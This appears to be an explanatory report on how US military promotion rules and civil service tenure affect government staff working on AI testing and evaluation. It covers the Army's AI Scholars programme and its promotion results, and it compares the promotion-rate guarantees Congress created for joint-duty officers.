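# Career protections for government staff with specialist AI safety and evaluation skills

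## How government promotion and job security work, and how a technical assignment can cost a career

Career protections are rules meant to keep government employees from losing promotion, work or pay because they took a specialist job. They matter for AI because governments now employ evaluation staff, who test AI systems and report on their performance and risks independently of those who build or buy them. Most of these staff work under personnel rules that legislators wrote with other jobs in mind. Three hypothetical testers in one US government office illustrate what can go wrong. An Army captain who has never commanded a company does good work there for three years, then loses out on promotion to captains who have. A civilian engineer receives a termination notice eight months into the job. A third tester, whom everyone wants to keep, leaves for an AI company that pays more. Ordinary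 features of US government employment make each outcome possible, and the captain and the engineer would need different protections.

### How officers rise, and why some have to leave

Apart from doctors, lawyers, chaplains and a few others, US military officers start at the lowest officer grade, and the services fill higher grades by promoting from within. A service that wants an experienced AI officer in ten years therefore has to keep a junior one now. Congress also caps the number of officers in each grade from major upward. According to *Military Officer Personnel Management*, a 2016 Congressional Research Service guide for legislators, the law allows an Air Force of 65,000 officers to have up to 14,073 majors, 9,417 lieutenant colonels and 3,211 colonels.

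Officers in that pyramid who received their commissions in the same year form a year group and come up for each promotion at about the same time. *Officer Career Management* (Robbert, Kidder and colleagues, 2019), a RAND study that draws heavily on interviews with the services' personnel officials, describes how a service uses dates of rank to draw a promotion zone. Most candidates are in the zone, a few are promising junior officers from below it, and the rest are officers above it whom an earlier board rejected.

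The service also sorts officers into competitive categories, groups whose members compete only with one another for promotion. A technical officer competes with infantry and artillery officers in a broad category, but with other technicians in a narrow one. Each category also has its own quota. The U.S. Navy's *FY26 RO5S Convening Order*, written for a Navy Reserve board due to meet in March 2025, sets the number of selections in each category as a percentage of the officers in the zone.

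A promotion board, which is a panel of senior officers, then reads personnel files and selects who moves to the next rank. It relies heavily on the evaluation reports in those files. In the Air Force, according to the National Academies' *Force Development, Utilization, and Retention*, superiors write one every year, and it often includes a recommendation on what the officer should do next. A Navy board may consider more than 1,000 candidates. Its members score each record at 100, 75, 50, 25 or 0, and candidates are ranked by their average score. In the Marine Corps, 21 members vote yes or no. In every service, the board selects officers in order, starting with the best file, until it fills its quota, so an officer can meet every requirement for the next grade and still not be selected. Civilian leaders can intervene even after the board has made its selections. The Congressional Research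 Service's *FY2027 NDAA* notes press reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth delayed or blocked promotions, though these concern generals and admirals, who are far senior to the captain in the testing office.

Robbert and colleagues give four usual reasons an officer is passed over for promotion: weak evaluations, a black mark such as a behavioural problem, missing military schooling, and a run of postings without the key developmental assignments. Those assignments are the jobs that a branch expects an officer to have done before promotion, with company command the standard example. A testing tour can keep an officer from completing the schooling and the key jobs because it uses up time. When Congress wrote the present law in 1980, it expected officers to spend about six years as captain, and three years of AI testing would take up half of that.

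It is harder to say how often this happens. Robbert and colleagues interviewed officials who saw no serious problem for officers who took a full-time master's degree or a posting outside their specialty, as long as they also reached their milestones on time. The officials saw a risk in doctorates, which take about three years, and in unusual careers such as flying-only posts for pilots. Army officials added that spending up to two years at graduate school just before the promotion board for major could hurt a captain with a middling file. These are the impressions of people who run the system, and nobody can check them against the boards' reasoning because boards do not give reasons for passing anyone over.

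Under the up-or-out rule, a captain or major whom boards have twice passed over for promotion must normally leave the service, so a delay in promotion can end a career. Congress expected about 80 per cent of captains to be promoted to major, at nine to eleven years' service, then 70 per cent of majors to lieutenant colonel and half of lieutenant colonels to colonel. The services can promote more when they are growing and fewer when they are shrinking. A captain who has to leave after eleven years is nine years short of the twenty needed for voluntary retirement. Selective continuation lets a service keep an officer's skills without promoting the officer. If the service needs the officer and another board agrees, a captain may stay until twenty years' service, or a major until twenty-four.

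The Navy had used forms of up-or-out since 1916. The *Officer Personnel Act of 1947*, which provided for the "promotion and elimination of officers", extended the practice across the military, and the Defense Officer Personnel Management Act of 1980 kept it. According to the U.S. Army's *Is "Up or Out" Holding Us Back?*, one reason was a belief, left by the Second World War, that commanders need youthful vigour. *The Defense Officer Personnel Management Act*, a paper from the Army's Command and General Staff College, lists uniform rules across the services and the ability to mobilise quickly as other concerns in 1947. A 1954 article for the U.S. Naval Institute described any promotion system in terms of the number of posts at each level, the speed at which people rise and the number who must leave. If the number of posts is fixed, juniors can rise quickly only if seniors leave.

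Defenders of up-or-out still argue this way. In 1980 the House Armed Services Committee credited it with giving the country "a youthful, vigorous, fully combat-ready officer corps". The committee acknowledged that a well-ordered system will pass over officers who are fully qualified for the next grade, because it deliberately produces more of them than there are posts. The officials in the RAND interviews likewise saw the 1980 law as the remedy for a period when junior officers could not move up. This is a serious argument for officers who lead troops in combat, but it gives much less reason to discharge a 35-year-old who is good at testing software. The same officials conceded as much when they asked for alternative technical tracks for cyber specialists and others in emerging fields. The staff college paper calls the whole time-based system antiquated.

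### Grades, probation and tenure in the civil service

Civilians face no up-or-out rule, but a civilian tester can be stuck in one grade for decades. According to Go Government, about 60 per cent of civilian federal employees are on the General Schedule, a pay scale with 15 grades. Agencies grade each job by its difficulty, responsibility and required qualifications, according to *General Schedule* by the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's personnel agency. Each grade has ten steps, each worth about 3 per cent of salary. The wait between steps grows from one year to three, so moving from the first step to the tenth takes 18 years.

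Employees who want to advance quickly have to win a higher-graded job, and past a certain point those jobs usually involve managing people. Nextgov's *Leadership qualities are most important in federal manager hiring* (2010) describes a study of this problem that year by the Merit Systems Protection Board, an independent agency that hears federal employees' appeals and studies the civil service. The board found that most federal career paths gave technical experts no extra pay or status for their expertise, so many of them sought supervisory posts despite having no interest in supervising or talent for it. The finding is old, but the career structure behind it remains. The Senior Executive Service, whose members lead major agencies, is above grade 15.

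New federal employees gain job security only after a probationary period. The Trump administration's executive order *Strengthening Probationary Periods in the Federal Service* (April 2025) sets the current terms. In the competitive service, where agencies hire through the standard open competition, probation lasts one year. In the excepted service, which covers posts that agencies may fill outside that competition, the trial period lasts two years, or one for people with veterans' preference. Employees used to gain tenure automatically unless the agency dismissed them before the period ended. Now the job ends unless the agency certifies, in the last 30 days of the period, that keeping the person advances the public interest. The administration said it made the change because agencies had been giving tenure to poor performers whom probation should have screened out. But the order also lets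 the agency head weigh the agency's "needs and interests", so a good tester can lose the job because priorities have changed.

The trial period in the excepted service covers the first two years in "the same or similar position", and earlier federal service counts towards it only if it was in the same agency and the same line of work. Under that wording, an official with ten years in government who moves into AI testing may have to serve a new trial period.

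Employees have few grounds for appeal during this time. For dismissals from 2 September 2026, OPM's *Streamlining Probationary and Trial Period Appeals* lets them argue only that the agency acted out of partisan politics or because of marital status, or that it skipped the required steps when dismissing them over something that predated the appointment. In the excepted service, only veterans hired under a special recruitment authority can use this procedure, and only in their first year. Complaints of race or sex discrimination go to a different body. The Trump administration carried out mass dismissals of probationary staff in early 2025 because they had so little protection. Fixed-term staff are also exposed, because the agency can let their appointments expire without dismissing them.

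An employee who completes probation gains tenure protection. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 7512. Actions covered* and the next section, an agency may remove the employee only "for such cause as will promote the efficiency of the service". It must normally give 30 days' written notice with specific reasons, allow at least seven days for an answer, and put its decision and reasons in writing. The employee may bring a lawyer and appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB). MSPB's *What is Due Process in Federal Civil Service Employment* explains that Congress wanted a career service whose members keep or lose their jobs based on competence.

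The statute exempts layoffs, formally called "reductions in force", from these protections, so an agency that abolishes its testing office does not have to find fault with any tester. Separate rules govern layoffs, and in July 2026 OPM rewrote them and took over appeals from the board, as reported in Government Executive's *OPM finalizes rules expanding its power over RIFs, employee appeals* (2026). OPM's guide to the change (2026) promises adjudicators who are separated from the officials involved, and decisions in layoff cases within 120 days. The board decided 55.8 per cent of its cases within that time in fiscal 2025. Even if OPM keeps its adjudicators separate, it now decides layoff appeals under rules it writes itself.

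Senior staff have lost job security as well. In June 2026 President Trump moved about 8,000 employees into Schedule Policy/Career, a class of posts that the administration regards as influencing policy and whose holders it can dismiss at will. *Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career* (Bednar, 2026) reports that OPM's director put 97 per cent of the positions at grade 15 or above, and that the list includes epidemiologists and health scientists. People in these posts can no longer appeal a dismissal to the board, according to *Trump Moves 8,000 Feds into Schedule Policy/Career Roles* (McKenzie, 2026), although OPM says its rule forbids loyalty tests and cannot be used for mass layoffs. Unions and other groups have sued. Technical experts usually have to rise into management to earn more, but the posts that lost protection are concentrated in the senior grades.

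In October 2026, the federal judge Jesse Furman ruled that firings the administration had based on the president's powers under Article II of the Constitution violated civil service law (Wagner, *Judge*, 2026). How much protection tenure gives therefore depends on the statute, the appeal body and the courts, and can change from year to year.

### Three losses and six protections

The captain is promoted more slowly, which can lead to dismissal under up-or-out rules. The engineer loses the job outright. The tester who went to industry left a safe job because staying meant forgoing higher pay, and a guarantee of fair treatment by a promotion board does not raise the government's pay limit. General Schedule base pay in 2026 stopped at $164,301, the top step of grade 15, before the supplement for expensive areas, according to My Federal Retirement.

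Governments have tried six broad kinds of protection.

| Protection | How it is meant to work | Loss it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Promotion-rate guarantee | The service must promote the protected group at least as often as a named comparison group | Slower promotion |
| Credit rule | The specialist assignment counts as one of the jobs an officer needs for promotion | Slower promotion |
| Separate track | Specialists compete against, or climb a ladder with, other specialists | Slower promotion; sometimes pay |
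| Timing flexibility | The officer can face the board earlier, later or more often than the standard timetable allows | Slower promotion |
| Tenure protection, with pay measures beside it | The agency needs cause, notice and reasons to dismiss, and the employee can appeal; better pay gives the employee a reason to stay | Loss of the job; pay forgone |
| Return right | Someone sent on assignment can come back to a post of the same grade | Loss of the job; slower promotion |

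Career protections act at different points. A credit rule changes what a promotion board counts, while a promotion-rate guarantee sets a target for the result without changing the board's criteria. Timing flexibility only gives people more time. The Army message *Eligibility Criteria for Officers Requesting to Defer Promotion Consideration* (2025) set out who could ask to defer consideration by the fiscal 2026 board for major. An officer who defers still has to find a company to command before the next board. Pay measures often use pay bands, broad salary ranges that replace several narrow grades, so that an expert's pay can rise without a move into management.

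### How to tell whether a protection works

If a board promotes 85 per cent of the officers in a protected group, that is little evidence that the protection works without the promotion rate for unprotected officers of the same grade, before the same board and preferably in the same competitive category. Even with that comparison, whoever selected the protected officers may have chosen people who would have been promoted anyway.

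According to the RAND study, in fiscal 2017 the Army promoted 84.5 per cent of officers who had earned a master's degree through its own programme of civilian graduate schooling, 69.1 per cent of those with other civilian master's degrees, and 69.8 per cent of those with none. Since officers with other master's degrees did no better than those without one, the degree itself can hardly explain the fifteen-point gap. Boards may value a degree that fills a stated Army need, or the Army may send people whose files are already strong; its officials said that an officer's chances after graduate school depend on the evaluations earned before it. The percentages do not show which explanation is right. The same doubt applies to the results of the Army's AI Scholars, officers whom it picks for graduate study in AI. Selection can also lower the results if commanders volunteer the people they can most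 easily spare.

Promotion rates for small groups vary widely by chance. If boards promote 70 per cent of a population, random groups of 20 officers from it will average 14 promotions, but about 97 per cent of those groups will have anywhere from 10 to 18, or 50 to 90 per cent. A single good or bad year for a cohort of that size is therefore weak evidence of anything. Resignations also distort the rate, because it excludes officers who give up and leave before the board meets.

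Researchers could get better evidence by comparing protected officers with others whose evaluations were equally good before the assignment, or by following applicants who narrowly missed selection. A rule change also provides evidence if the gap between the groups changes when the rule does and nothing else changes then. To test tenure protection, researchers could look at a round of cuts and compare employees who had just finished probation with colleagues in the same office who were a few weeks short of finishing. The two groups should hardly differ in ability, so if the cuts fall mostly on employees still on probation, their probationary status is the likely reason.

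## The US Army's AI Scholars and their first promotion boards

The US Army's AI Scholars programme takes junior officers out of their ordinary careers for about four years to study AI and then work on it. The scholars mainly build AI systems, but a captain who spent as long testing them would reach the promotion board for major with the same gaps in their personnel file. The board selected four of the first seven scholars to face it on time.

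### Whom the Army picks, and for what

The Army launched the programme in 2019 to train its own professional AI developers. According to the U.S. Army's *Artificial Intelligence Task Force Welcomes Inaugural Class of AI Scholars* (2020), the first class had 20 officers and five civilians. They began a two-year master's degree in data science or data engineering at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh on 31 August 2020. Chapman (2022) reported on their graduation in *AFC recognizes Army AI Scholar and Technician Program graduates*. Graduates go on to spend 24 to 36 months at the Army's Artificial Intelligence Integration Center, also in Pittsburgh, building AI products for the rest of the force. When the class graduated, one of its members, Captain Blaine Kuehnert, spoke of the opportunities the programme had opened for a future career.

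*The Army Built an AI Talent Pipeline* (Fairbank, 2026), an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, is less hopeful. Captain Nathaniel Fairbank belonged to the programme's second class, built an AI chat system called CamoGPT at the centre, and now commands a rifle company. Fairbank believes in the programme and argues for its reform. The institute publishes such articles as unofficial opinion. The promotion count and the description of the rating rules below are both Fairbank's.

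According to Fairbank, the program takes roughly 20 officers a year, and they owe at least five years of service after graduation. If every class were full, that would keep over a hundred scholars in uniform at any time. But in Fairbank's year, Carnegie Mellon rejected 12 of the Army's 20 nominees as academically too weak. The most technical degree track had room for ten scholars a year but admitted three in 2021.

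Older Army scholarships, such as the Olmsted and Downing programmes, take senior captains or junior majors who have already completed their military schooling and key developmental assignments and earned a run of strong evaluations. The AI programme takes senior first lieutenants and junior captains who have none of these yet. The Army has sensible reasons to choose younger officers, who remember more of their technical degrees, have more years left to serve and are more numerous. But the promotion board for major then considers them just as they finish their AI work, or before.

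### Five and a half years of work in four and a half

An officer usually becomes a captain four years after commissioning and a major about six years after that. The board for promotion to major meets earlier, roughly four and a half years into the captaincy. Fairbank calculates that an AI scholar needs five and a half years to meet the requirements: two years of graduate school, two years at the AI centre, six months of military schooling and at least twelve months in a key developmental job. Boards strongly prefer 18 to 24 months in the key job, and 24 months would raise the total to six and a half years. House moves, courses with no free places and the wait for a company to command all add more time.

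How much this hurts an officer depends on when they start school. Fairbank counts from promotion to captain, but some scholars enter as lieutenants. A lieutenant who starts a year before making captain has five and a half years until the board, which is exactly the minimum needed if there are no gaps between postings. An officer who starts a year after making captain has only three and a half years, less than the programme alone takes. The Army could remove part of the conflict by choosing officers slightly earlier, although they would have even less experience with troops.

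Career managers offer scholars who are running out of time two options. They can move to another career field, because the basic branches, such as infantry and artillery, do not count time at the AI centre as a key developmental job. Or they can ask to defer the board. Fairbank regards both as forced choices. The Army does not warn applicants about them, and the application form even requires officers to promise not to change career field during the programme. Fairbank thinks deferral leads to the same late promotion as rejection. This slightly understates the value of deferral, because it does not count as a rejection, and under the up-or-out system a second rejection normally ends a captain's career.

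### Ratings in a unit full of selected officers

Scholars who do fit everything in face another difficulty in the way the Army rates officers. According to the Modern War Institute article, the senior officer who rates a group of captains may give the top mark, "Most Qualified", to no more than half of them. The others usually get "Highly Qualified", which boards take to mean below-average potential despite the wording.

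The cap is unlikely to hurt a strong captain in an ordinary battalion, because weaker captains can take the lower marks. Officers on other Army scholarships keep that advantage because they go to different posts after graduating. AI scholars all go to the same centre, where they compete with one another for the higher marks.

Suppose the centre has 40 scholars, in two classes of 20, and each receives one report a year. The rater can give at most 20 top marks a year, so the average scholar gets one over a two-year tour. If the same people get top marks both years, half of the scholars leave with two and half with none. If each year's marks are independent of the last, a quarter leave with two, half with one and a quarter with none. Recruiting better scholars would not change any of these numbers.

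Fairbank writes that promotion to major typically takes at least three top marks, ideally with one from a key developmental job. Scholars receive no ratings in graduate school, so one may reach the board with two reports from the AI centre and one from a command, and would then need the top mark on all three. Three top marks cannot be a strict requirement across the Army, though. If half of all reports received top marks at random, only half of captains with five reports would have three or more, and boards usually promote more than half. Board members more likely forgive a weaker report in a long record and have less reason to do so in a short one.

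Other units also have to divide top marks among talented people, and Fairbank gives the example of the 75th Ranger Regiment, an elite infantry force. But captains join the regiment with several reports on file, including some from their time in command, and many have already been selected for major. Raters elsewhere in the Army can also save the top marks for commanders and give the lower mark to an officer who is about to leave the service or who holds a minor staff job. At the AI centre, everybody holds much the same kind of post, and the service obligation keeps them all in the Army until the board meets.

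A well-informed board could correct for this by treating a lower mark from a unit of hand-picked officers as better than it looks. It is unknown whether boards do this for the AI centre, but they are probably less familiar with a small technical office in Pittsburgh than with a famous regiment.

### Four of seven

The board promoted four of the seven, or 57 per cent. Fairbank compares this with the more than 80 per cent of captains who are normally promoted on time, and adds that the three it rejected were not weak candidates. Between them they had studied at West Point, Princeton, MIT and Carnegie Mellon, and one was among the three officers in the most technical track in 2021. The Army had spent over $350,000 on each, including tuition and their pay while they studied.

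Seven people is a very small sample, however. If scholars had the same 80 per cent chance as other captains, a group of seven would average 5.6 promotions, and four or fewer would be promoted about 15 per cent of the time. Two more selections would have put the scholars at 86 per cent, above the rate for other captains. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the scholars' promotion rate runs from about 18 to about 90 per cent. The count alone does not prove Fairbank's claim that the failures are "not a statistical anomaly", though the claim may be true. The timetable and the rating cap are much better reasons to think that scholars are at a disadvantage.

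The 80 per cent benchmark is uncertain. It matches what Congress expected, but Army Times' *major select rates returning to normal* (2015) reported that the Army's "selection opportunity" for major averaged 108 per cent from 2001 to 2011 and fell to 70 per cent in 2014. This rate can exceed 100 per cent because it divides everyone a board selects, including early and late candidates, by the number of officers in the promotion zone. The share promoted on time is therefore lower than the selection opportunity whenever a board also picks people from outside the zone. If the true on-time rate for the scholars' board was 70 per cent, four or fewer on-time promotions would occur 35 per cent of the time; if it was 85 per cent, they would occur 7 per cent of the time.

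Fairbank's benchmark also mixes competitive categories. Army National Guard AGR Jobs' *MILPER 25-090 Fiscal Year 2025 (FY25) Active Component (AC), Major (MAJ)* (2025), a jobs website's copy of an Army message, is probably about the board that considered the seven. It covers captains in four categories: operations, operations support, force sustainment and information dominance.

Differences in who reaches the board could also bias the comparison in either direction. Lieutenant General Stitt (2023) told the House Armed Services Committee that of every 100 second lieutenants, about 50 are still serving in their tenth year, when the board for major usually considers them. Many resign as soon as their service obligation ends. If officers with poor prospects are more likely to resign, the captains who remain are a stronger group than the one that started. AI scholars still owe the Army years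 of service and cannot leave, so the weaker ones also face the board. Their promotion rate could then be lower even if nobody held AI work against them. But the fiscal 2025 message allowed captains to opt out of consideration, and any scholar who did so is missing from the seven. Scholars with the largest gaps in their files had the most reason to opt out, which could make the group's promotion rate higher.

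Details about the seven would be more useful than another percentage. If the four who succeeded had all commanded a company and the three who failed had not, the timetable would be a convincing explanation. Fairbank names the universities of the three but does not give their ratings or say whether they had finished a key developmental job. Fairbank also reports that a lieutenant colonel at the AI centre used to manage scholars' careers and resolve clashes in their timetables, but that this post was empty for a year while the three were making important career decisions. A lack of advice may therefore be part of what went wrong, and the Army could restore that advice without changing its promotion rules.

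### The thirteen who came next

Fairbank's article appeared on 14 January 2026, a week before the next board for major, which was due to consider thirteen more scholars. The previous board could have promoted those thirteen early but chose none of them. Boards promote few officers early, so that result means little.

According to another Army message, which Army National Guard AGR Jobs (2026) reposted in February, the new board was to sit from about 21 January to about 18 February. Immediately afterwards, a second board was to choose officers for a ten-month residential staff course starting in summer 2027. It would consider only captains whom the first board had selected for major, so a captain's chance of further schooling also depended on the first board's decisions.

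The Army does not appear to have published how the thirteen fared, answered Fairbank's article, or announced a later board for major. West Point Association of Graduates' *West Point Graduates Selected for Promotion in 2026* (2026), posted in September, links to a list of the association's members chosen for major. It includes no promotion rates and does not identify the AI scholars, many of whom did not attend West Point.

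The second board's missing promotion figure matters more than the first board's figure. At a true rate of 80 per cent, the second board would be expected to promote ten or eleven of the thirteen. If it promoted only seven, about the same proportion as the first board, a result that poor would occur by chance only 3 per cent of the time. For the two boards together, with eleven promotions out of twenty, the probability would be 1 per cent. If the second board promoted ten or eleven, the combined rate would be 70 or 75 per cent, leaving little to explain. The Army could settle the matter by releasing the missing figure alongside the promotion rate for other captains.

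Evidence on resignations will take longer. Fairbank states that the Army is losing its AI talent, but that is still mostly a forecast, since the first scholars' service obligations begin to run out in 2027. They will then be eight to ten years short of retirement, which Fairbank considers too far away for a pension to keep them in the Army. In 2024 the median starting salary for graduates of one of the Carnegie Mellon degrees that scholars take was $150,000, before bonuses and shares, and officers also bring an active security clearance. Some would leave for such jobs even if every board had promoted them. To show that missed promotions drive people out, the Army would have to compare resignations among promoted scholars with those among scholars who were passed over.

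### Fitting the AI tour around command

Most of Fairbank's remedies change the order of a scholar's early career, and the Army could adopt them without new legislation. Officers could do their military schooling before graduate school, or do it remotely and complete any compulsory attendance in the summer between the two academic years, which would also avoid a move across the country. They could leave the AI centre after one year if they needed to start a key developmental job. The model is the Goodpaster Scholars programme, which lets officers study, work in their specialty and command in whatever order suits them. A bolder version would put the whole AI tour after the key developmental job.

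Fairbank's durations can show which of these changes would fit into the four and a half years between promotion to captain and the board.

| Arrangement | Total with one year in a key job | Total with two years in a key job |
|---|---|---|
| Programme as designed | 5.5 years | 6.5 years |
| Military schooling done remotely during the degree | 5 years | 6 years |
| One year at the AI centre | 4.5 years | 5.5 years |
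| Remote schooling and one year at the AI centre | 4 years | 5 years |
| AI tour postponed until after the board | 3.5 years | 4.5 years |

Remote schooling is not enough by itself. A one-year tour just fits. The Army allowed this for Fairbank, who returned to the infantry in time to stay competitive, but most scholars do not get that option. An officer who starts as a new captain can have the two years in a key job that boards like best only by postponing the tour. If the tour is postponed, the board also reads reports from ordinary units, where a scholar is not competing with other scholars for the top mark.

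These changes would hurt the AI centre. In Fairbank's plan, the first year there is for mentoring and learning how an engineering team works, so an officer who then leaves for a command goes just as the training becomes useful. If every scholar did this, classes of 20 would keep 20 officers at the centre instead of 40. If they went after the board instead, they would arrive 18 months or more after finishing their degrees, with less current AI knowledge, and the Army chose young officers largely because their technical knowledge was fresh. An office that tests AI systems would also have to choose between experienced testers and promotable ones.

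Fairbank also wants someone to take charge of the scholars. A career manager in a branch such as infantry looks after hundreds of officers and meets only one or two AI scholars at a time, so the advice scholars get differs from branch to branch. The U.S. Army's *Army launches ‘adaptive promotion model’ pilot for officers* describes a new trial of more flexible promotion timing for doctors and dentists, which Fairbank would extend to AI officers immediately. The U.S. Army's *Army establishes new AI, machine learning career path for officers* (2025) announced a career field for AI officers. Fairbank welcomes the field but would not move every scholar into it, because at the centre the best infantry tools came from infantry officers and the best logistics tools from logisticians.

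### What the logistics branch did

According to Fairbank, the logistics branch under Lieutenant General Michelle Donahue rewrote its career model so that work as a data engineer or data analyst counts as key developmental from captain through lieutenant colonel. This lets the branch keep AI officers without sending them back for a separate key job. If two years of data work count as the key job, a scholar needs two years of school, two of data work and six months of military schooling, or four and a half years in total.

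Two AI scholars, an engineer officer and an infantryman, transferred to logistics because of the change. Both held demanding combat qualifications, so their old branches would have wanted to keep them. It is encouraging that a rule about career credit could attract them, but there were only two, and the Army as a whole gained nobody. Their old branches lost the mixture of field experience and technical skill that Fairbank wants every branch to have. If other branches copied the rule, officers could stay where they were and the Army would gain more.

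Fairbank has no figures on whether boards promote logisticians who hold these data jobs, which is the more important test. A branch can declare that a job counts, but board members still compare the officer's reports with those of captains who have led soldiers. The cap on top marks also applies to data engineers, although the problem is smaller if the branch spreads them among ordinary units.

### Whether a future commander can skip command

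There is a reasonable case for leaving the rules alone. A board choosing captains for promotion to major is judging how they will do in future jobs, and many majors go on to plan operations for companies and later to command battalions. Time as a company commander is some of the best evidence a board has of how a captain handles soldiers, discipline and risk. A brilliant officer who has spent four years at a university and a software centre may still be a poor choice to lead 600 people. On this view, the board that rejected three scholars may have done its job properly, even though they had degrees from Princeton or MIT.

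Fairbank's proposals for the AI tour are largely consistent with this. They would let scholars complete a command before the board, and none would have the board excuse a captain who has not. In Fairbank's own career, a year at the AI centre proved compatible with a rifle company. The argument that infantry officers build the best infantry tools also depends on scholars having served in the infantry, and it is stronger if they return to it.

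The objection is stronger against the logistics rule, which lets an officer earn credit all the way to lieutenant colonel in data jobs. Logistics is probably the easiest branch in which to defend such a rule, because much of a senior logistician's work is forecasting demand and tracking supplies. The rule would be harder to defend in the infantry. For officers who mean to spend the rest of their careers testing AI systems, a year commanding a rifle company is a long time away from technical work. The Army gains little by requiring it of them, but as long as they compete with future battalion commanders for the same promotions, a board has good reason to prefer the captains who have commanded.

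## Promotion-rate guarantees for joint-duty and acquisition officers

In the 1980s, promotion boards had a reason to pass over officers who had worked outside their own service, because other candidates had spent those years in the jobs the service valued most. Boards now have much the same reason to pass over AI Scholars. Congress responded in 1986 with promotion-rate guarantees for officers on joint duty, which is work in organisations that several services share. In 1990 it gave a similar guarantee to acquisition officers, who develop, buy and test weapons. Auditors and researchers have over a decade of promotion results for joint-duty officers, and these test a career protection much better than results for a handful of AI Scholars can.

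### Why officers avoided joint duty

An officer on joint duty might work at the Joint Staff, which serves the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, or at a regional command that directs ships, aircraft and ground troops together. The officer's own service still runs the promotion board. According to *How Many Can Be Joint?* (Harrell, Schänk and colleagues, 1996), a RAND study for the Joint Staff, numerous witnesses told Congress in the mid-1980s that the services typically sent second-rate officers to joint posts and removed them as quickly as possible. The witnesses also said that officers thought such posts hindered their careers. A failed attempt to rescue hostages in Iran and the invasion of Grenada had by then shown how poorly the services worked together.

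Not every service behaved this way. *An analysis of Naval officers serving on joint duty* (Kovach, 1996), a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, quotes a congressman who had investigated the matter and told senators in 1982 that some services tried to send their best people to the Joint Chiefs' staff, while officers in others regarded it as "a way station". Joint duty's bad reputation could also sustain itself. If a service sent weak officers to joint posts, promotion boards would later reject many of them, giving good officers another reason to stay away.

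Joint duty also took up time that ambitious officers needed for other jobs. GAO's *Military Personnel* (1988), a briefing from Congress's audit agency, traced the careers of officers recently selected as generals and admirals. The typical Air Force officer's longest unbroken spell away from squadrons and wings was 3.8 years, while the typical Navy officer's longest spell ashore, excluding shore commands, was 2.8 years. Congress at first set a minimum joint tour of three and a half years, which would fit into a successful Air Force career but not into most naval ones. Combat officers could serve as little as two years, and Congress later cut the standard tour to three.

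### The targets Congress set

The Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986, which reorganised the Defense Department, set promotion objectives for three groups of officers. Those who had served on the Joint Staff were to be promoted at least as often as officers who had served at their own service's headquarters. The same standard applied to joint specialists, a new category of officers who normally had both joint schooling and a joint tour. Officers in other joint posts were to be promoted at least as often as the average for their service. Each comparison applied within one service, grade and competitive category.

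The promotion rate for officers at service headquarters is a demanding benchmark because the services send many of their strongest officers there. Congress chose it to make the services share those officers with the Joint Staff.

Title 10, section 662 of the United States Code requires the defence secretary to ensure that "the qualifications of officers assigned to joint duty assignments" are good enough that the officers are "expected, as a group, to be promoted" at the required rate. The duty therefore concerns which officers the services send to these assignments. The section does not instruct promotion boards to select anyone, and it gives officers who are passed over no right to promotion. When a group fell short of the required rate, the secretary had to report the failure to Congress and explain what the department would do about it.

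### Better results, except for Navy captains

GAO's *Military Personnel* (2002) checked the objectives over fourteen years by counting how many promotion groups met the benchmark. Each group was one grade in one service in one year.

| Officers | Benchmark | Groups that met it, fiscal 1988–94 | Groups that met it, fiscal 1995–2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Staff | Service headquarters staff | 43 of 68 (63%) | 55 of 60 (92%) |
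| Joint specialists | Service headquarters staff | 26 of 52 (50%) | 37 of 50 (74%) |
| Other joint posts | All officers in the service | 41 of 82 (50%) | 60 of 84 (71%) |

The success rate rises in all three rows by more than chance would readily explain. If joint officers and their comparison group had identical prospects, luck alone would put the joint officers behind in about half of all groups, so a 50 per cent success rate does not necessarily mean that boards were penalising officers for joint duty. A service that wants to meet the target nearly every time has to send officers who are clearly better than the benchmark. The 92 per cent for the Joint Staff suggests that the services were doing this by the late 1990s.

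Harrell and colleagues had warned of the problem. Many groups were tiny. At one Army promotion board, all but one branch had fewer than ten candidates with Joint Staff service. They recommended reporting an average over several boards beside each year's result, so that a service would not have to assign too many strong officers to joint posts to guard against bad luck.

The Navy missed the objective for promoting officers in joint posts outside the Joint Staff to captain, its equivalent of colonel, in every one of the fourteen years. Luck cannot explain this, because at even odds it would happen about once in 16,000 tries. The Army met the same objective in two of those years, the Marine Corps in six and the Air Force in ten. At the rank below, all four services met it with few exceptions after 1994.

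The target for other joint posts was hard to meet partly because of how it was calculated. It left out joint specialists and anyone who had served on the Joint Staff, who tended to do well, but the service average still included them. Suppose a board promotes half of 600 candidates, including 50 of the 100 who have done joint duty. If 40 of those 100 are specialists or Joint Staff officers and 28 of them are promoted, only 22 of the other 60 are, or 37 per cent. The service misses the target by 13 points even though joint officers as a whole are promoted at the same rate as everyone else.

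The mix of specialties can also distort the comparison. Harrell and colleagues construct a hypothetical board that promotes 60 per cent of candidates in one specialty and 40 per cent in another, with joint officers promoted at the same rate as their colleagues within each. The joint officers' overall rate is still lower, at 47 per cent against 51, because a larger share of them come from the specialty with the lower rate.

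But the Air Force usually passed under the same formula, so the Navy must have had a further problem, probably the demands of a naval career. All 48 of the new admirals in GAO's 1988 analysis had held one command as a commander and another as a captain, and almost all had also been second-in-command of a ship, submarine or squadron. The officers with the best prospects had the least time for joint duty, and the Navy may have filled many joint posts with people whose chances of such commands were already declining.

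### Too few specialists

The benchmark for joint specialists was demanding, and defence officials told GAO that the department was selective in giving officers the label because everyone who held it counted towards the promotion target. The Navy's selection board, according to Kovach, chose only officers it considered promotable. The department had just over 12,000 joint specialists in 1990. By 1997 the number had fallen by 56 per cent, as specialists left faster than the department named new ones. When GAO reported in 2002, about 2,700 officers had met the requirements without receiving the label.

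The shortage mattered because the same Act reserved certain critical joint posts for specialists. In fiscal 2001, specialists filled 331 of these 808 posts, other officers filled 311 under waivers, and the rest were empty. One cause was the promotion target, which was meant to protect specialists but gave officials a reason to create fewer of them. Commanders also often preferred candidates who were not specialists.

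Harrell and colleagues describe other ways a service could satisfy the measure without serving its purpose. It could give the specialist label to a rising officer it never intended to assign to a second joint post. It could also withhold the label from a strong officer in an ordinary joint post, because a specialist's promotion no longer counted towards the target for those posts.

Many officers did not want the label either. They told GAO that it would single them out for repeated joint tours, which would keep them away from their own service too long and hurt their chances of promotion. They thought it was useful mainly to future generals and admirals. The protection applied to the group's promotion rate, but each officer was still judged by a board from a service that expected time in its own jobs. An AI tester might reasonably refuse a specialist label on the same grounds if it led to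 a series of testing posts and the board still expected command experience.

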